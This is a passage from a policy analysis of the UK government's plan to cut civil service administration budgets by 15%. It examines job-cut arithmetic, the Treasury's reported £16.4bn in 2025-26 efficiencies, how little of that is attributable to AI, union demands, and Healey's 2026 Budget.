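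The 10,000 job cuts that Reeves had mentioned are much too few to meet the target by themselves. If they had to supply the whole £2.2bn, each would have to save £220,000 a year. The result is very different at more realistic costs per post:

| Average annual cost of a post | Saved by cutting 10,000 posts | Posts to cut to save £2.2bn |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £0.5bn | 44,000 |
| £75,000 | £0.75bn | 29,300 |
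| £100,000 | £1.0bn | 22,000 |
| £220,000 | £2.2bn | 10,000 |

At £50,000 a post, cutting 10,000 jobs would save £500m of the £2.2bn target. Reeves never claimed that those cuts would be enough. The other £1.7bn would have to come from office rents, consultants, contractors, software and advertising, or from many more job cuts. According to HM Treasury, in 2025-26 the Cabinet Office already saved about £42m by controlling communications and marketing spending across government, and HMRC saved about £26m on software licences, hosting and old systems. Even if all of this, about £68m, came out of administration budgets and recurred every year, it would be only 3% of the target.

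### Whether the back office can supply the money

In *Rachel Reeves's civil service cuts must be a spur for reform*, also written for the Institute for Government, Thomas called savings on this scale from "back office" work "a fiction". He agreed that departments could shrink their human resources, communications and policy teams, but not by nearly enough. He expected the cuts to reach jobcentres and probation officers, because much of the civil service's work is serving the public directly.

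Thomas is probably right about the back office, but his point about the front line needs qualifying. Even if the whole £14.1bn went on pay, it would employ only 282,000 people at £50,000 each. The civil service had the equivalent of 516,455 full-time staff in mid-2025, so other budgets must pay for at least 234,000 of them. Those budgets cover most front-line staff, so closing a jobcentre would do little to help a department meet the 15% target.

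Front-line services could still suffer in other ways, because departments' efficiency plans cover them too. Also, if a prison loses its human resources officer, the governor may have to do the paperwork.

Reeves answered doubts like these by pointing to technology. Thomas himself thought that some of the biggest savings from technology might come in front-line services, which is a little awkward for Reeves because her target covers administration.

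Thomas was more positive about Reeves's decision to set the target as a limit on spending. Previous governments had set targets for the number of civil servants and missed them, and he thought such targets distorted decisions. A department that must employ fewer people can replace an employee with a contractor and end up paying more. A spending limit removes the reason to do this. Thomas also praised Reeves for linking the savings to a multi-year spending review, which gave departments time to plan.

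He also worried about capability. In the cuts of 2010-15, some departments lost people they needed almost immediately afterwards for Brexit. A department that lets staff go because AI can do their routine work may similarly lose the people who know what to do when the work stops being routine.

Another objection was that talk of reform masked a shortage of money. The Independent saw growing evidence that the urgent need to save was the main reason for the government's changes. In *Rachel Reeves's spring statement 2025* (2025), the Institute for Government criticised Reeves for changing policy in response to a fairly ordinary movement in the forecast, a habit it associated with the previous Conservative government.

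The government could reply that it has since reviewed its spending properly. According to Global Government Forum's *UK Spending Review sets out how government will make reform*, the Treasury described the June 2025 exercise as the first "zero-based" spending review in 18 years, meaning that departments had to justify their existing spending as well as any increase. All of them identified savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028-29. The review came late, but it is a reasonable answer to the objection about method.

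### Whether the fund is large enough

The Institute for Government welcomed the Transformation Fund, because departments often have to spend money before they can save it. But it thought £3.25bn would "not go far" across the whole public sector and should be only a small part of the government's reform plans. The fund averages about £1.1bn a year, roughly 0.2% of day-to-day departmental spending.

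The £1.2bn that DSIT received for digital work in the Spending Review partly met this objection. But the UK government says the digital and AI savings also depend on departments continuing to invest, "particularly in foundational programmes". That means paying for work such as replacing old systems and tidying up records, which is easy to postpone when a budget is shrinking.

Skilled staff also cost money. BCS's *Tech headlines from the spring statement 2025* (2025) highlighted the government's commitment to make one in ten civil servants digital professionals by 2030. That would be about 52,000 people if the civil service stayed at its mid-2025 size. Thomas pointed out that attracting people with marketable skills requires salaries that are at least "not insultingly low". Departments therefore have to pay some staff more while spending less overall, and the target does not account for this.

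### Jobs and voluntary exits

The Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), which represents roughly 170,000 civil servants, was preparing a strike ballot in October 2026. According to Kaye (2026) in *The Re:View 16 October 2026*, a newsletter from the think tank Re:State, its demands include an end to "damaging job-cut programmes" and guarantees against compulsory redundancies, as well as a 10% pay rise, an £18 minimum hourly wage and progress towards a four-day week.

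The pay demand would make the 15% target much harder to meet. If a department's pay bill rises by 10% and its budget stays the same, it can afford about 9% fewer staff.

The union opposes compulsory redundancies, whereas Thomas thought a few rounds of them would improve the management of poor performers. The government has so far funded voluntary departures. In its *Efficiency delivery plans supplementary document*, it said that the Government People Group, the civil service's central personnel team, would support departments through "funded exits". This partly meets the union's concern but does not rule out compulsory redundancies.

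The £150m that Reeves set aside for exits would pay for only 3,000 at £50,000 each, or 10,000 at £15,000 each. Departments can also leave posts empty when people resign or retire, which is cheaper, but then the vacancies depend on who happens to leave and not on where AI has reduced the work.

Announced job cuts can also exaggerate the saving. The Cabinet Office said it would shed 2,100 jobs, but The Independent reported that 900 of these were transfers to other parts of Whitehall. Transfers make the Cabinet Office smaller without reducing what the government spends on pay. The department had also already announced cuts of 400-500 posts. If the remaining 1,200 included those, only 700-800 were new.

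According to Worlidge, the mid-2025 total of 516,455 was the highest in almost 20 years and followed nearly uninterrupted growth since 2016. About half of the growth up to 2024 was in operational jobs such as prison officers and immigration caseworkers. The number of policy officials, whom Reeves did want to cut, was still rising quickly.

This is the starting point for her plan, not a result of it. Losing 10,000 people would reduce the total by 1.9%, leaving it still high by recent standards. Civil Service World's *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the new prime minister was again arguing for a smaller civil service.

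### The £16.4bn reported for 2025-26

There is no result yet for the 15% target either. Departments measure the cut from 2025-26, so its first year is 2026-27, which ends in March 2027.

The Treasury has published figures for a different target. In autumn 2024, before the Spring Statement, Reeves had asked departments for efficiencies and savings worth 2% of their day-to-day budgets in 2025-26, services included. On 21 October 2026 the Treasury announced that they had delivered £16.4bn, or 4.1%. Efficiencies made up £9.2bn of this and savings £7.2bn. (Here a saving is a reduction in planned spending that does not come from greater efficiency, such as a cancelled programme.)

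| Department | Efficiencies, £m | Savings, £m | Total as share of day-to-day budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and social care | 6,355 | 3,993 | 5.2% |
| Education | 984 | 1,152 | 2.3% |
| Defence | 439 | 377 | 2.1% |
| Home Office | 253 | 367 | 3.4% |
| Housing and local government | 7 | 588 | 15.7% |
| Work and pensions | 417 | 31 | 4.4% |
| Environment | 54 | 379 | 9.4% |
| Justice | 159 | 96 | 2.2% |
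| Transport | 190 | 0 | 2.3% |
| HMRC | 137 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Cabinet Office | 61 | 62 | 14.8% |
| Six other departments | 134 | 187 | 2.8-10.6% |

(The shares exclude depreciation and overseas aid from the budgets.)

Every department saved more than 2%, a good result on the government's own terms. Health accounted for £10.3bn, or 63% of the total savings, but the other departments together still saved about 3%.

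Efficiencies alone look less impressive, at about 1.4% of budgets outside health. Nine of the 17 departments would have fallen short of 2% without savings such as dropped programmes. The housing ministry has the highest percentage in the table, but only £7m of its £595m total came from working more efficiently. The target allowed departments to count savings, but dropping a programme is poor evidence that the state has become more productive.

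Departments calculate the £16.4bn by comparing what they spent with what they would otherwise have expected to spend, so it does not mean that spending fell by that amount. Suppose a service cost £90m last year and its managers expected it to cost £100m this year. They spend £3m on new software and deliver the same service for a further £92m. The department reports an efficiency of £5m after deducting the cost of the software, although it has spent £5m more than last year. This is a fair way to measure efficiency, but the result depends heavily on the £100m, which is the department's own estimate. The Treasury checked the figures with departments' finance teams, but the National Audit Office has not audited them.

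None of the £16.4bn has AI's name on it. The Treasury sorts the efficiencies by type:

| Type of efficiency | £m | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and service redesign | 2,590 | 28.2% |
| Other | 2,398 | 26.1% |
| Workforce and organisation | 1,934 | 21.0% |
| Markets and competition | 1,364 | 14.8% |
| Estates | 539 | 5.9% |
| Technology and digital transformation | 366 | 4.0% |

Technology is the smallest category, at £366m. It covers automation, moving services online and closing old systems, so AI probably accounts for only part of that sum. But some AI gains may be counted in other categories, since service redesign includes digital processes and the workforce category includes higher productivity. "Other" is mostly a single total from NHS England with no breakdown.

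The Treasury chose to publish ordinary examples of savings. The Department for Work and Pensions saved about £24m by improving its online services so that fewer people needed to phone, and NHS Property Services saved £2m by fitting LED lights. If AI had produced a large saving in 2025-26, the Treasury would have had good reason to mention it.

The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026) asked the Chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did. This seems a modest request, particularly as the Treasury calls its release a one-off. From 2026-27 the large departments will report their own efficiencies in their annual reports, so anyone who wants a total will have to add up the departments' figures. A separate line for AI in those reports would help test the claim Reeves made on television.

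### What Healey has kept and changed

Many of the easier savings were already in the plans when Healey took over. Alencar (2026), in *Reeves' 'ambitious' £14bn savings plan leaves Healey with a Budget headache*, wrote a month before the Budget that Reeves had already taken all the easy savings. The £14bn is the yearly gain departments have promised by 2028-29. HMRC, for example, reported £137m of efficiencies in 2025-26 and has promised £773m a year by 2028-29, more than five times as much.

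The Institute for Fiscal Studies advised Healey against seeking further savings. In *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*, Harvey-Rich (2026) argued that the priority should be to deliver the ambitious plans departments already had. Kaye quoted Helen Miller, the institute's director, as saying that pencilling in cuts Healey had no intention of delivering would make the Budget "a work of fiction".

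The advice is sound because a department already relying on a large gain would have to achieve the new one as well, from the same staff and computers.

In his Budget of 28 October 2026, Healey announced a review of NHS productivity and AI as part of a "digital overhaul" of government meant to reduce spending. Pye (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported that Healey aimed to let staff "spend time with patients, not admin". That would be worthwhile but, as with the probation tool, it would not lower the pay bill.

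Healey also wants to save money by giving local areas more responsibility, which he said would reduce "double running between central and local government". This carries a similar risk to the Cabinet Office's transfers, because closing a post in Whitehall saves money only if a council does not have to create another to do the same work.

Healey's new money for AI has purposes other than cutting costs. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports that he announced more than £700m for AI safety and British technology firms. That is about 17 times what Reeves gave the Frontier AI Exemplars in March 2025. Pye reported £140m for investment in British AI companies whose products the NHS will use. Buying a stake in a company does not cut a department's running costs, though this may be good industrial policy and may lead to better tools.

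The Institute for Government's *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* (2026) argued that ambitious Budget announcements need backing up. Thomas had said much the same to Reeves 19 months earlier, when he told ministers they now needed a plan.

In his *Budget 2026 speech* (2026), Healey praised Reeves for bringing "fiscal discipline" and said that he had rejected "slashing public services". He has a reason to keep her final-year cut, because the savings fall in 2029-30, when HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) shows a margin of £15bn against the stability rule, compared with £22bn a year later. He could use the Spending Review he has promised for 2027 to decide whether departments can cut their administration budgets by 5.6% in a single year.
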